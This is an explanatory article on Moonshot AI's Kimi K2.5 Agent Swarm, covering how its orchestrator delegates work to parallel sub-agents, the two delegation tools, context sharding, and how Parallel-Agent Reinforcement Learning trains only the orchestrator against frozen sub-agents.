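# Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm and Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning

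## Agents, sub-agents and the January 2026 release

Agent Swarm is a mode of Kimi K2.5, a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. A main agent, the orchestrator, splits a task into parts and assigns them to up to 100 sub-agents, which work at the same time. Moonshot used Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL) to train the orchestrator to decide whether, when and how to split the work.

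### The agent loop

A language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a browser or a program for running code. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, known as a tool call. The software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the updated text and writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

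Suppose a user wants the founding year of each of 100 companies. The agent searches for the first company, opens a page from the results, finds the year and moves on to the second. Each search and each opened page is one step. The Kimi Team (2026) counts steps the same way in *Kimi K2.5*, the technical report on the model. Its step limits cover tool calls and other interactions with the environment, so reasoning between two calls, however long, uses no steps.

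Such reasoning takes up room in the agent's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The window has to hold everything the agent has read and written during the task. In Moonshot's tests of K2.5, it held 256,000 tokens. Web pages fill it quickly because even when the agent needs only one date from a page, the rest of the page is loaded too.

### Learning from scored attempts

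A developer can teach a model to use tools by training it to imitate good examples, and Moonshot began this way, using sample responses from its earlier models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the request to the final answer. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for acting, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far.

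For each training task, the Kimi Team has the current policy produce several rollouts and compares each one's reward with the average of the group. Suppose four attempts at the company table get 90, 50, 60 and 40 per cent of the years right, and the reward is simply that share. The average is 0.6. The first attempt stands 0.3 above it, so training raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt; the second and fourth stand 0.1 and 0.2 below, so their tokens become less likely; the third sits exactly at the average and pushes in neither direction. For a single token, the quantity that training tries to increase is

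clip(ρ) × (r − r̄) − τ × (log ρ)²

where r is the reward of the rollout that contains the token, r̄ is the group's average, and ρ is the probability of the token under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The other two ingredients are brakes. Clipping means that once log ρ leaves a fixed interval, the token's reward no longer pulls on the model. The last term, weighted by the constant τ, penalises any large departure from the old policy. The Kimi Team found the clipping essential for keeping training stable on long tasks with many tool calls, and PARL rests on the same algorithm.

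The value r − r̄ is the same for every token in a rollout, so training penalizes a clever search in a bad attempt along with everything else in that attempt. It takes many attempts to distinguish the good move from the ones around it. This is already a problem with one agent, and it is much worse with a hundred.

Moonshot sets the reward by rule when a rule can check the answer, as with a founding year. For open-ended tasks, it uses another model as the grader. It also adds a reward for staying within a token budget.

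### Why one agent is slow on broad tasks

If each of the 100 companies took two ten-second steps, which are invented but plausible figures, the agent would need 200 steps and about 33 minutes. With 200 companies, it would need over an hour. The Kimi Team calls this "linear scaling of inference time" and gives it as the main reason for building the swarm. A faster model would shorten each step, but the total time would still grow in proportion to the number of companies.

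A single agent can also run out of context window. If the search results and page for one company come to 5,000 tokens, fifty companies come to 250,000, which nearly fills the window with half the list still to go. Moonshot AI's post *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes almost the same case, a single agent surveying a hundred companies. When the window fills, the software summarises or folds away the earlier history, which loses details and makes later reasoning worse. In Moonshot's own benchmark runs, a task that overran the window counted as a failure unless the test allowed this kind of trimming.

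If ten sub-agents take ten companies each, each one needs 20 steps, or a little over three minutes, and reads about 50,000 tokens, well within its own context window. It then returns a list of ten years to the orchestrator. The sub-agents still take 200 steps in total, and the orchestrator adds a few more to assign the work and merge the lists, so the swarm does slightly more work than the single agent. It finishes sooner because the sub-agents work at the same time. Moonshot reports a speedup of up to 4.5 times on broad searches.

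This arithmetic holds only if each company can be researched independently. If the user asks where the founder of a certain company's largest supplier went to university, the agent must find the supplier, then the founder, then the university, so nine extra agents would have nothing to do. The Kimi Team accepts that working step by step may be good enough for simpler, shorter tasks, but criticizes it for wide searches and problems with many branches.

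A single agent can sometimes run several queries at once. The search tool in Moonshot's own swarm set-up accepts parallel queries, and a single agent with such a tool could look up ten companies in one step. This would save a good deal of time, but all the results would go into the same context window, which would then fill in fewer steps. Using separate sub-agents spreads the results across several context windows, which a better search tool does not do.

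### What Moonshot released

Moonshot AI released K2.5 and Agent Swarm on 27 January 2026, according to its help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The technical report followed on 2 February. Moonshot had already released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and a reasoning version, K2 Thinking, in November 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Kimi K2.5* on the day K2.5 came out.

K2.5 gets its size from K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Many of these parameters sit in 384 separate blocks, called "experts", and the model activates only eight of them for each token. It therefore uses 32 billion parameters per token, about three per cent of the total. This takes far less computation than using all of them would, which matters when a single request may start a hundred agents.

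Users could run the model on Kimi.com and in the Kimi app in four modes: Instant, Thinking, Agent and Agent Swarm, which was labeled beta. Instant and Thinking are chat modes, and Thinking adds extended reasoning. Agent comes with preconfigured tools. Agent Swarm adds the sub-agents, and *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's release post, describes it as a "research preview", with a limit of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls per task.

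Developers could also pay for K2.5 by the token, at $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch. Moonshot offered the swarm beta on more limited terms, on Kimi.com with free credits for paying users on the higher tiers. By the spring of 2026, Moonshot's membership table listed 50 swarm uses on the $39 monthly plan, 120 on the $99 plan and 240 on the $199 plan. The same plans allowed 150, 360 and 720 ordinary agent tasks, so Moonshot was treating one swarm use as roughly equal to three agent tasks. Access has since widened. Moonshot's *Pricing details*, which uses new plan names, lists Agent Swarm under Plus, the first of four plans, and the service now runs on a later model, Kimi K3.

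### What is open and what is not

Moonshot called K2.5 open-source, but not all of its components appear to be public. Anyone can download the trained model's weights (its parameter values) from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under a modified MIT licence that allows commercial use with attribution. But the European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Kimi K2.5* (2026), found no weights for the base model, the version before the final rounds of training, and no code in the project's GitHub repository. The PARL training code is therefore missing from the place where one would expect to find it.

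The technical report partly fills the gap. It gives the formula for the PARL reward, the definitions of the two tools the orchestrator uses to create sub-agents and assign them work, the orchestrator's instructions, and the step limits for each test. It omits the training tasks and the numerical weights in the reward formula. A competent programmer could use these pieces to build a working swarm around the downloaded model, which presumably retains whatever PARL taught the orchestrator, since PARL was part of its training. But the report doesn't give enough detail to repeat that training, so nobody outside the company can check, for instance, how much of the orchestrator's behaviour is due to PARL.

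Moonshot's release materials don't include the code that runs the swarm on Kimi.com. The company did open-source Kimi Code, a coding assistant, and Moonshot AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the command-line version mentions agent swarms by September 2026. Kimi Code is a separate product, though it shares the idea and most of the name.

### Delegation by hand and by training

Systems of cooperating agents existed before K2.5. Anthropic described a multi-agent research system in June 2025, and the Kimi Team cites that account when discussing the bottlenecks of step-by-step work. Engineers usually build such systems by hand, deciding the roles, writing instructions for each, and setting the rules for when one agent passes work to another.

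Moonshot AI tells a story from the same month about how tedious this can be. An employee who traded stocks as a hobby wanted Kimi to gather market information every day. She wrote a Python program that had the model check the news for broad trends, look up how many shares had risen by the daily limit, dig further if certain conditions held, and combine the findings. She stopped at about the hundredth line of if-else rules, when she realised she was "hand-coding a multi-agent system". The company says this led to the idea of Agent Swarm, that a model already able to use tools on long tasks might work out how to divide the labour itself.

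Moonshot had also trained agents by reinforcement learning before, including Kimi-Researcher in 2025. The AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* reports that the company described the model behind OK Computer, an earlier agent product, in similar terms. PARL extends this practice to delegation. The policy can create a sub-agent as one of its actions, and training can make that action more or less likely, as it can any other.

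This is the basis of Moonshot's claim to novelty, that the swarm runs "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". The newsletter The Batch drew the same contrast with predefined workflows in a passage quoted by InfoQ (2026), because the model itself decides when it needs a sub-agent and what the sub-agent should do. Willison read the claim more modestly, as meaning that the model was better at long sequences of tool calls and had been trained to break a task down for several agents.

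The modest reading seems safer. Nobody writes a list of roles in advance, which is a real difference from the stock-market program, but people at Moonshot did decide that one orchestrator would direct many sub-agents and how many steps each could take. They also wrote the delegation tool's description, which includes the advice to "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible, to maximize performance". In one showcase in the technical report, K2.5 assigns 32 sub-agents to 32 long video files. The orchestrator's recorded reasoning cites a file of written instructions to use parallel sub-agents for large videos, so in that run, at least, a person had already decided that the work should be split.

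Since version 2.3.2, released on 25 October 2026, Moonshot's coding assistant, Kimi Code, handles tasks directly unless the user asks it to delegate, and it can start a swarm only after the user turns on swarm mode. The next day's release added a warning about high usage.

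## How the orchestrator runs a task, step by step

A swarm run starts with a single agent, the orchestrator, which receives the user's request and works in the same loop of tool calls as any other agent. In the set-up published in Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator can search the web, open web pages and PDFs, click and type on them, and run code in Python or a command shell. It could do a whole task with these tools, but two more, `create_subagent` and `assign_task`, let it delegate.

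### The two delegation tools

The orchestrator defines a sub-agent by calling `create_subagent` with two fields. `name` is a unique label, such as "company_researcher". `system_prompt` contains standing instructions that the sub-agent reads before any particular task. These instructions should set out its role, capabilities and boundaries.

After the orchestrator defines a sub-agent, work starts only when it calls `assign_task`, giving the sub-agent's label as `agent` and the task as `prompt`. Each assignment launches a new agent with the configuration defined under that label, so the orchestrator can define one company researcher and launch ten, each with a different list of companies.

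All four fields are required and hold plain text. There is no field for a deadline, a choice of model or a list of permitted tools. The orchestrator also has no tool for correcting a sub-agent that is already running, so it has to give the right instructions at the start.

Several sub-agents can run at once because a language model can write several tool calls before reading their results. If the orchestrator writes ten `assign_task` calls together, the software starts ten agent loops, each of which sends its own requests to the servers running the model. The orchestrator then waits. Its action and the sub-agents' work make up one stage, which ends when the slowest sub-agent finishes.

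According to Moonshot AI's *Built-in Tools* documentation, the company's coding assistant, Kimi Code, starts five sub-agents immediately and one more every 0.7 seconds, so the hundredth starts a little over a minute after the first. Kimi Code waits for all of them and gives the main agent one combined report. By default, it stops any sub-agent that runs for more than two hours and marks it as failed.

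A new sub-agent starts with its system prompt and its task. It can't look up the user's original request or anything the orchestrator has read, so the orchestrator must pass on whatever the sub-agent will need. Moonshot AI's *Agents and Subagents*, which covers an early version of the coding assistant, also says that all the necessary information has to go into the prompt.

The sub-agent then searches and reads until it writes its answer or reaches its step limit. The software returns only its final message to the orchestrator, as the result of the `assign_task` call. The orchestrator does not receive the pages the sub-agent opened, its wrong turns or its reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Agents and Sub-Agents* quotes a reminder to Kimi Code's built-in sub-agents that "your final message is the entire handoff".

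In the published K2.5 set-up, only the orchestrator has the two delegation tools. A sub-agent can search and browse, but it can't create sub-agents of its own.

### A table of 100 companies

Suppose a user lists 100 software companies and wants a table with each one's founding year, head-office city and number of staff. The companies and calls below are invented, but the calls use the published fields.

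The orchestrator first runs a search or two, in case someone has already compiled such a table. Finding none, it defines a sub-agent:

```
create_subagent
  name: company_researcher
  system_prompt: You find facts about companies. Prefer official
    registers and annual reports to news articles. "Founded" means
    the year of legal incorporation. "Staff" means employees at the
    end of the last financial year. If you cannot find a figure,
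    write "not found". Do not estimate.
```

It divides the list into ten groups of ten and writes ten assignments in one go. They differ only in the companies they name:

```
assign_task
  agent: company_researcher
  prompt: Find the founding year, head-office city and staff number
    of the ten companies below. Return one line per company, with
    the source and any doubt about a figure.
    Companies: Aldermere Software, Brannock Data, ...
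```

Ten sub-agents now work at the same time. The one with this list searches for Aldermere Software, opens its annual report, finds the three facts and goes on to Brannock Data. After its tenth company, it writes its only message to the orchestrator, which begins:

```
Aldermere Software | 1998 | Ghent | 412 | annual report | no doubts
Brannock Data | 2004 | Leeds | not found | company register |
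  its website gives 2003 as the founding year
```

When the last of the ten messages arrives, the orchestrator has 100 lines, but the table isn't finished. Six staff numbers are missing. One sub-agent has also noted that a company on its list now belongs to a company on another sub-agent's list, so the parent's staff number may include the subsidiary's.

The orchestrator can handle these cases in a second round. It defines a "fact_checker", whose system prompt requires a second source for every figure, and assigns it the doubtful rows. The prompt has to include the first answers and the reasons for doubting them, since the checker has no record of the earlier work. After the checker replies, the orchestrator runs a short Python script to join the lists and confirm that each of the 100 companies appears once. It then gives the user the table, with any remaining gaps marked.

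The tools don't require this second round. The orchestrator could paste the ten lists together and stop, and the table would look much the same to the user.

### Where the roles come from

The company researcher and the fact checker are the same model with different instructions, as are the AI Researcher, Physics Researcher and Fact Checker in the diagram that accompanied Moonshot's release post, *Kimi K2.5*. When the orchestrator judges that a task needs a specialist, it writes a label and a system prompt for one. In Moonshot's tests, the software then ran another copy of K2.5 with that prompt.

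A Physics Researcher therefore starts with no more knowledge of physics than a Fact Checker, but its prompt can still change where it searches, what it accepts as an answer and how it reports. Some tasks depend on these differences. In one of Moonshot AI's examples, a product plan goes to a sceptical investor, a veteran product manager, an ethicist and a head of customer service, each looking for a different kind of problem. In another, twenty "writers" continue Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, each in a different literary style.

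For the company table, the definitions of "founded" and "staff" probably matter much more than the title "researcher". The technical report compares the swarm with a single agent, but not with a swarm whose sub-agents all have the same general instructions, so its results don't show how much specialised roles help beyond having more agents.

Because the orchestrator writes the sub-agents' roles, it may also have to tell them to check their sources. For its single-agent search tests, the Kimi Team wrote a system prompt with rules about confirming uncertain facts, preferring trustworthy sources and citing them. The orchestrator's printed prompt describes the tools and urges efficiency, but has no such rules.

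Boundaries set in a system prompt work only if the model follows them. A sub-agent told never to change a file can still do so if it has a tool for changing files. Kimi Code can instead restrict which tools a sub-agent has. Moonshot AI supplies three ready-made roles, including an "explore" sub-agent that can only read and a "plan" sub-agent with no access to the command shell. Developers can add other roles, each with a list of permitted tools that the software checks before carrying out a call. An early version of Kimi Code had a tool for creating sub-agents during a run, with the same two fields as K2.5's `create_subagent`, but according to Moonshot AI it was switched off by default.

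### Thirty-two videos of Black Myth: Wukong

Moonshot's most detailed published example is the showcase with 32 video files, which together show a complete playthrough of the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* and total 24 hours and 40 gigabytes. The user asked for a web page with a timeline of events and the times when the player's character went up a level.

The orchestrator listed the folder's contents and, following its written instructions for large videos, created one sub-agent for each file. The first sub-agent received the location of the prologue video, an estimated length of five to eight minutes, and a filename for its analysis. It extracted 82 still frames, examined the video, saved its findings and returned a short message. In its recorded reasoning, it called the orchestrator "the user", presumably because the task arrived where a person's request normally would.

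If the estimate of the video's length was right, 82 frames meant one every four to six seconds. At that rate, the full 24 hours would yield roughly 15,000 to 24,000 frames. In its long-video benchmarks, the Kimi Team tested K2.5 on 2,048 frames at reduced resolution. To cover the whole game, a single agent would have had to sample frames much less often or forget earlier videos as it went.

When the analyses were finished, the orchestrator read the 32 files and picked out scenes for the page. It then created nine more sub-agents to cut the clips. This had to be a separate round because the orchestrator couldn't choose the clips until it had the analyses. Finally, it built the web page itself.

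In the clip-cutting round, the orchestrator left less for the sub-agents to do. One assignment included the exact command to run in ffmpeg, a video-editing program, so the sub-agent had little to do except run it. The orchestrator could have put all nine commands in a short script. It had also planned to take thirty seconds from the prologue, starting at 5:40, but the assignment asked for ten. The sub-agent had only the assignment to go by, so it cut ten seconds and reported success.

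Each sub-agent returned one message and also saved a structured analysis to a disk that the orchestrator could read, so the message didn't have to include every detail. A shared folder could also let one sub-agent read another's notes, although the published run shows no sub-agent doing so.

Moonshot published the finished web page and pointed to the source videos. The technical report doesn't check the timeline or the level-up times against those videos, so the example is better evidence of how the swarm divides work than of how accurate the results are.

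### Separate context windows

Sub-agents read the sources and return short reports, so most of the text never enters the orchestrator's context window. If each of the 100 companies requires one web page of 8,000 tokens, the pages total 800,000 tokens, about three times what a 256,000-token window can hold. Ten sub-agents would read 80,000 tokens each, and if each returned a 600-token report, the orchestrator would receive only 6,000 tokens.

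The Kimi Team calls this "context sharding". Moonshot AI compares it to giving each sub-agent its own notebook and having it report only its key conclusions. The separation also keeps a confusing page about one company from distracting the sub-agents researching the others.

In principle, a hundred sub-agents could hold 25.6 million tokens between them. Two days after the release, a developer on Reddit asked whether the orchestrator would become a bottleneck at that scale. Moonshot's staff replied that the separate working memories let them "scale the total context length in a new dimension", according to the article *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms*. They added that the orchestrator has to give each sub-agent a suitably sized task, and that it sometimes doesn't use parallel agents at all.

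That answer only partly removes the bottleneck, because the orchestrator still has one window, and a hundred reports of 2,560 tokens would fill it. Each sub-agent's job must therefore fit in its own window, and all the reports together must fit in the orchestrator's. Moonshot AI's *Agents and subagents*, a help page for Kimi Code, reflects both limits in recommending sub-agents for clearly bounded work that takes a lot of reading and produces a short output.

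Shorter contexts also reduce the number of tokens processed, because the model has to take account of everything already in an agent's context at every step. If a single agent had a window large enough for all 100 pages and took one step per page, it would process 8,000 tokens at the first step, 16,000 at the second and 800,000 at the last, or about 40 million in total. Ten sub-agents with ten pages each would together process about 4.4 million.

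Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, saw a similar effect when it built its own version of the swarm. A single long-context agent used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 per cent of a set of files, and 95 per cent of those tokens were earlier text sent again. The swarm covered the files with 5.6 million tokens. Providers can store text they have already processed and charge less for reusing it, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens.

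### Trimming a single agent's history

Developers who want to keep to one agent can make room in its window by removing old material. The Kimi Team compares the swarm with three ways of doing this, which would affect the company search differently:

- **Hiding old tool results.** The software removes the web pages from earlier steps but keeps the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrote down that Aldermere was founded in 1998, it still has the date. If it didn't write down the staff number, it has to open the page again. Moonshot used this method for K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.
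- **Summarising.** A model condenses the history into a shorter text, and the agent continues from there. The summary may keep all the founding years but drop the note that two registers disagreed about one of them.
- **Discarding everything.** The software clears the history once it reaches a set length, and the agent starts again. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, proposed this method, and Moonshot used it for K2.5 on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts.

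Discarding the whole history raised K2.5's BrowseComp score considerably. When an agent is looking for one obscure fact, much of its history may consist of failed searches, so it loses little by starting fresh. For a table of 100 companies, discarding everything would be the worst of the three methods, unless the agent had saved its rows in a file.

The Kimi Team objects that all three methods are reactive. They start only when the context window is nearly full, whereas a swarm divides the material before any agent has read it. On BrowseComp, the Kimi Team found that the swarm was more accurate than a single agent that discarded its history, and needed fewer critical steps.

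A sub-agent's report is also a summary, so the contrast is less sharp than the phrase "sharding rather than truncation" suggests. The orchestrator loses everything left out of the report unless the sub-agent has saved it somewhere. But the sub-agent writes its report after finishing its part of the task, with all its pages still in view and with instructions about what to return, whereas summarizing in the middle of a long search requires guessing what will matter later. This is a real advantage if the orchestrator has asked for the right things.

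The two approaches can also work together. If a sub-agent has to read fifty long documents about one company, it may fill its own context window and have to trim its history like any other agent.

### Where the design strains

The published tools give sub-agents no way to message each other. If one learns that a company has changed its name, it can't tell another that is searching for the old name. It can only report the change in its final message, and by then the other sub-agent may have finished. A sub-agent also can't ask the orchestrator a question while it is working. It has to guess, or stop and return the question as its answer.

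The orchestrator can handle some of these dependencies by working in rounds, as it did with the Wukong clips. In an example from Moonshot AI, the user wants the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subject areas. The orchestrator researches and defines the areas before sending out 100 sub-agents. But every extra round means waiting again for the slowest sub-agent, and rounds don't help when each step depends on the one before, as in the search for a supplier's founder. In February 2026, Moonshot said it planned to let sub-agents communicate directly.

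A short report can also hide a choice the sub-agent made. Suppose a company had been trading since 1971 but took its present legal form in 1998. If the sub-agent reports only 1998 as the founding year, the orchestrator can't tell that 1971 was another possible answer. It could ask for sources and doubts, as in the example above, and open the page itself when something looks odd, but opening the page for every row would mean doing the reading it had delegated. Kimi Code lets the main agent resume an earlier sub-agent with its context intact, but the K2.5 tools have no field for this.

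Reports can also contradict one another. Moonshot presents this as a strength, saying that reconciling the different conclusions of independent agents prevents groupthink. Separate contexts do stop one sub-agent from copying another's answer, but all the sub-agents are copies of the same model and may share its mistakes. Ten matching reports are therefore weaker evidence than matching reports from ten independent researchers. When the reports differ, the orchestrator has to choose between them based on a few lines from each.

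Some contradictions come from the way the orchestrator divided the work. Sergey Alexashenko, a user quoted on the blog thezvi, tried the swarm on a spreadsheet. It seemed to get about 800 cells right, but the orchestrator had split the work by rows, and each sub-agent used slightly different definitions for the columns. If "staff" includes contractors in one row but not in the next, for example, the figures may be useless for comparison even if each is defensible.

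Splitting by columns would give each definition to a single sub-agent. But with three columns and all the facts on the same pages, three sub-agents would each have to read 800,000 tokens, which is the problem the swarm was supposed to solve. Splitting by rows and fixing the definitions in a shared system prompt, as in the company example, uses fewer tokens. The K2.5 tools allow this approach but don't require it.

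Kimi Code's later swarm tool comes closer to requiring it. According to Moonshot AI, the main agent writes one template with a blank and a list of up to 128 items, and the software creates a sub-agent for each item by filling in the blank. Every new sub-agent therefore receives any definition in the template in the same words. But all the new sub-agents in a call share one profile, so a researcher and a fact checker with different profiles would need separate calls.

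## What is trained and what is kept frozen

Every agent in a swarm is the same kind of model working under different instructions, but PARL trains only on the plans, `assign_task` calls and final answer that the orchestrator writes. During training, the sub-agents run on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through its development. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, calls these copies frozen because nothing that happens in a run changes them.

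In training, PARL treats the report a sub-agent returns from `assign_task` like the results of a web search. It takes the report as given and adjusts only the text the orchestrator wrote before and after it. A sub-agent may take fifty steps to research ten companies, but those steps aren't part of the training objective. Its final message counts as an observation that the orchestrator reads.

Moonshot also trained K2.5 to use tools as a single agent, and a frozen copy saved partway through training presumably has much of that skill. But PARL never teaches a sub-agent how to work for an orchestrator. Moonshot says it left this out because it is hard to decide which agent deserves credit for a result, and because training all the agents together can be unstable.

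### Five reports and one mistake

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long attempt earned its reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a run that helps show why several agents make this harder. The paper's system isn't Moonshot's, but it also has a main agent and parallel sub-agents.

The task is to find the number of extras (runs not credited to any batter) in a cricket match from the 1980s. The only clues to the match include a very rare kind of dismissal, three players out without scoring and three run out. The main agent found five matches that might fit and sent a sub-agent to check each one against the same list. Four sub-agents ruled out their matches. The fifth reported that Pakistan v England in Karachi, on 20 November 1987, met every condition, with 20 extras in one innings and 14 in the other. The main agent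 rechecked the scorecard and correctly answered 34.

Suppose the sub-agent checking India v Australia in 1986 had counted four run-outs instead of five. That match fails anyway because only one player was out without scoring, so the answer is still 34 and the run earns the full reward. If every agent shared that reward, training would make the careless count more likely. Now suppose the sub-agent on the Karachi match had missed one of the three players who failed to score. All five matches would seem to fail, and the reward would be zero unless the main agent caught the mistake. If every agent shared that zero, training would make the other four sub-agents' correct work less likely.

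Even when the answer is right, the log doesn't show which agents did well. Wu and colleagues note that the sub-agents supplied the figures in the five reports and nobody checked them independently, so one of the rejections could be based on a miscount.

The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose each of five sub-agents makes a fatal mistake one time in ten, independently of the others. A sub-agent that does everything right will still be in a failed run 34 per cent of the time, because at least one of the other four has made a fatal mistake. With 100 sub-agents and a mistake rate of one in a hundred, that figure is 63 per cent.

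Careless sub-agents still do worse on average, so a shared reward can work if there are enough runs. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, derive this for a single model that plays both planner and worker. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of everything the agents wrote, multiplied by the probabilities of the tools' responses, which don't depend on the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the direction in which to change the model's parameters, written ∇, splits the same way:

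∇ log P(run) = Σ ∇ log π(orchestrator's actions) + Σ ∇ log π(sub-agents' actions)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an action. Multiplying this expression by the run's reward and averaging over many runs gives the direction that raises the expected reward. The reward multiplies both sums, so giving every worker the team's score is mathematically sound, but noisy. Mo and colleagues trained a model this way and report an average relative improvement of 18.38 per cent over single-agent baselines on three sets of questions.

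PARL drops the second sum. This loses nothing as long as the sub-agents run on separate, fixed weights, because changing the orchestrator's parameters then has no effect on how they behave. Dropping the sum also removes a large amount of noisy text from training. If an orchestrator writes 5,000 tokens and ten sub-agents write 10,000 each, the orchestrator's share is less than 5 per cent of the total.

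Freezing the sub-agents doesn't solve credit assignment for the orchestrator. In the failed version of the cricket run, the orchestrator chose the right five matches and wrote a good checklist, yet training would still make both choices less likely. Training penalises the orchestrator for every sub-agent's mistake. The orchestrator can prevent or catch some of these mistakes, for instance by asking for the full scorecard or sending a second sub-agent to a promising match, and over many runs training can favour such habits.

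In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) also train only the orchestrator, but they try to separate its good decisions from its bad ones. They keep a run's history up to a chosen decision, have the orchestrator make that decision again, and run each version to the end. In the cricket example, this could mean keeping the same five matches but trying two different plans for checking them. Any difference in outcome would then come from the plan or from luck later in the run, not from one attempt starting with a better list.

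To allow for luck, the method's reward accounts for how many attempts followed a decision. One success in one attempt scores 0.83, while four in four scores 0.996. The method beat the strongest competing orchestrator on each of seven benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. This supports assigning credit more finely within the orchestrator, but the comparison doesn't include joint training of the workers.

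### Why changing both agents can be unstable

Because the sub-agents are frozen, the orchestrator can rely on what it has learned about them until Moonshot replaces the checkpoint. If they were trained at the same time, each agent would be learning from a partner that keeps changing. For example, the orchestrator might learn that a sub-agent can research ten companies before its reports get worse, but training the sub-agent could soon change that number to six or twenty. Meanwhile, the sub-agents would be adapting to ten-company assignments that the orchestrator might stop giving.

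*Kimi K2.5* credits this separation with "more robust convergence". Its evidence is a training curve on which accuracy rises smoothly while the amount of parallel work gradually increases. The figure has no curve for a jointly trained swarm, so it shows that PARL was stable but not that joint training would have failed.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the lead agent and sub-agents together in *WideSeek-R1*, using a small model with 4 billion parameters. The lead agent could start up to ten parallel sub-agents per turn, and every agent in a run received the same credit. This worked, but they had to limit the influence of runs with many agents, which they did by averaging the training signal over the agents in each run. The averaging also discouraged the lead agent from repeatedly creating sub-agents without improving the answer.

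Xu and colleagues also found that letting sub-agents create their own sub-agents severely destabilised training, so they turned that ability off. K2.5's published set-up has the same two-level limit. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that joint training is manageable with ten small workers and some precautions, but they provide much less evidence about a trillion-parameter model with a hundred workers.

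### The policy objective, term by term

Because the sub-agents are frozen, the training objective leaves out their tokens. How much each remaining token changes the model depends on the same formula that Moonshot uses for single agents, clip(ρ) × (r − r̄) − τ × (log ρ)². The objective in *Kimi K2.5* sums this over the remaining tokens in K attempts at a problem, divides by N, the number of those tokens, and averages the result over many problems.

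Training compares each attempt's reward, r, with the group's average, r̄, so an easy problem doesn't make every attempt look good. This comparison also lets the orchestrator learn whether to delegate at all. Suppose in four attempts at the company table, the orchestrator works alone once, uses five sub-agents twice and uses fifty once. If the two attempts with five sub-agents score highest, training makes the tokens that led to that choice more likely.

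If all four attempts get the same reward, r − r̄ is zero for each of them and the orchestrator learns nothing from the comparison. This can easily happen early in training, when the orchestrator may work alone on every attempt and fail every time. PARL adds temporary rewards to get it to try delegating.

Mo and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all divide r − r̄ by the spread of rewards in the group, but Moonshot's formula doesn't. Two attempts with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 therefore push the model only slightly, by −0.01 and +0.01. Dividing by the spread would make that push as strong as if one attempt had failed completely and the other had succeeded.

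Dividing by N gives every token the same weight, so a long attempt has more influence than a short one. If one orchestrator writes 8,000 tokens and another writes 2,000, the first contributes four times as many terms to the sum.

If the orchestrator gave "assign" a probability of 0.20 when it wrote the token and now gives it 0.24, the ratio ρ is 1.2. The ratio can move away from 1 because training has changed the model, or because Moonshot uses different software for generating text and for training, which can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a long run with many tool calls, the model may learn from a sequence it would no longer produce.

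Moonshot's clipping rule does not use the reward for a token whose probability has changed too much since the attempt, whether the attempt was good or bad. This is stricter than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method from 2017. Suppose a token has become twice as likely since the attempt, and the attempt scored below average. PPO would still use the low reward to reduce the token's probability, and would reduce it more strongly because the ratio of the new probability to the old is high, while Moonshot's rule would leave the reward for that token out of the update.

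Anyone rebuilding the method would have to resolve a small inconsistency between the printed formula and its explanation. The formula clips ρ between two constants, α and β, but the explanation applies the same limits to log ρ and describes both constants as positive. A token whose probability hasn't changed has a log ρ of zero, so it would fall outside that range. The lower limit on log ρ presumably has to be negative.

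The penalty in the last term is the same whether a token's probability rises or falls by a given factor. Doubling the probability and halving it both give (log ρ)² a value of 0.48, while raising it by a fifth gives only 0.033. The penalty doesn't depend on the reward. As the formula is printed, it also continues to apply after clipping has removed the reward's effect, so if a token's probability has moved too far, the penalty pulls it back towards its earlier value.

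### Small sub-agents and 100,000 tasks

Moonshot has to run the sub-agents in every training attempt, even though it never trains on what they write. Running them may take up most of the training time. In Xu and colleagues' system, generating the attempts took nearly 90 per cent of the time in each training step. If the proportion is similar for K2.5, leaving the sub-agents out of the update saves relatively little time, and making them faster to run would save more.

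Moonshot trains the orchestrator with small sub-agents first and larger ones later. While the orchestrator is still learning to write complete assignments, it doesn't need the most capable sub-agents to carry them out. The risk is that it also learns habits suited to weak sub-agents, such as giving them very short lists or checking everything twice, and must unlearn them after the switch. *Kimi K2.5* gives efficiency as the reason for this order, but doesn't state the models' sizes, say when the switch takes place or compare the result with using large sub-agents throughout.

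The training software treats every agent task as a coroutine, a piece of a program that can pause and let others run, so an orchestrator waiting for its sub-agents doesn't have to hold up unrelated tasks. A task can also start other tasks, which lets the software handle a swarm as one task that has launched several others. Each task receives an environment from a shared pool, with its own tools and a sandbox for running code in isolation.

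A program called the Rollout Manager can run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once. This limit applies to the whole training system, which also trains single agents, and not to the sub-agents of one orchestrator. If every run used an orchestrator and 100 sub-agents, the system could hold about 990 swarms. The manager also supports partial rollouts, in which it pauses a long attempt and continues it in a later round of training so that it doesn't delay the others.

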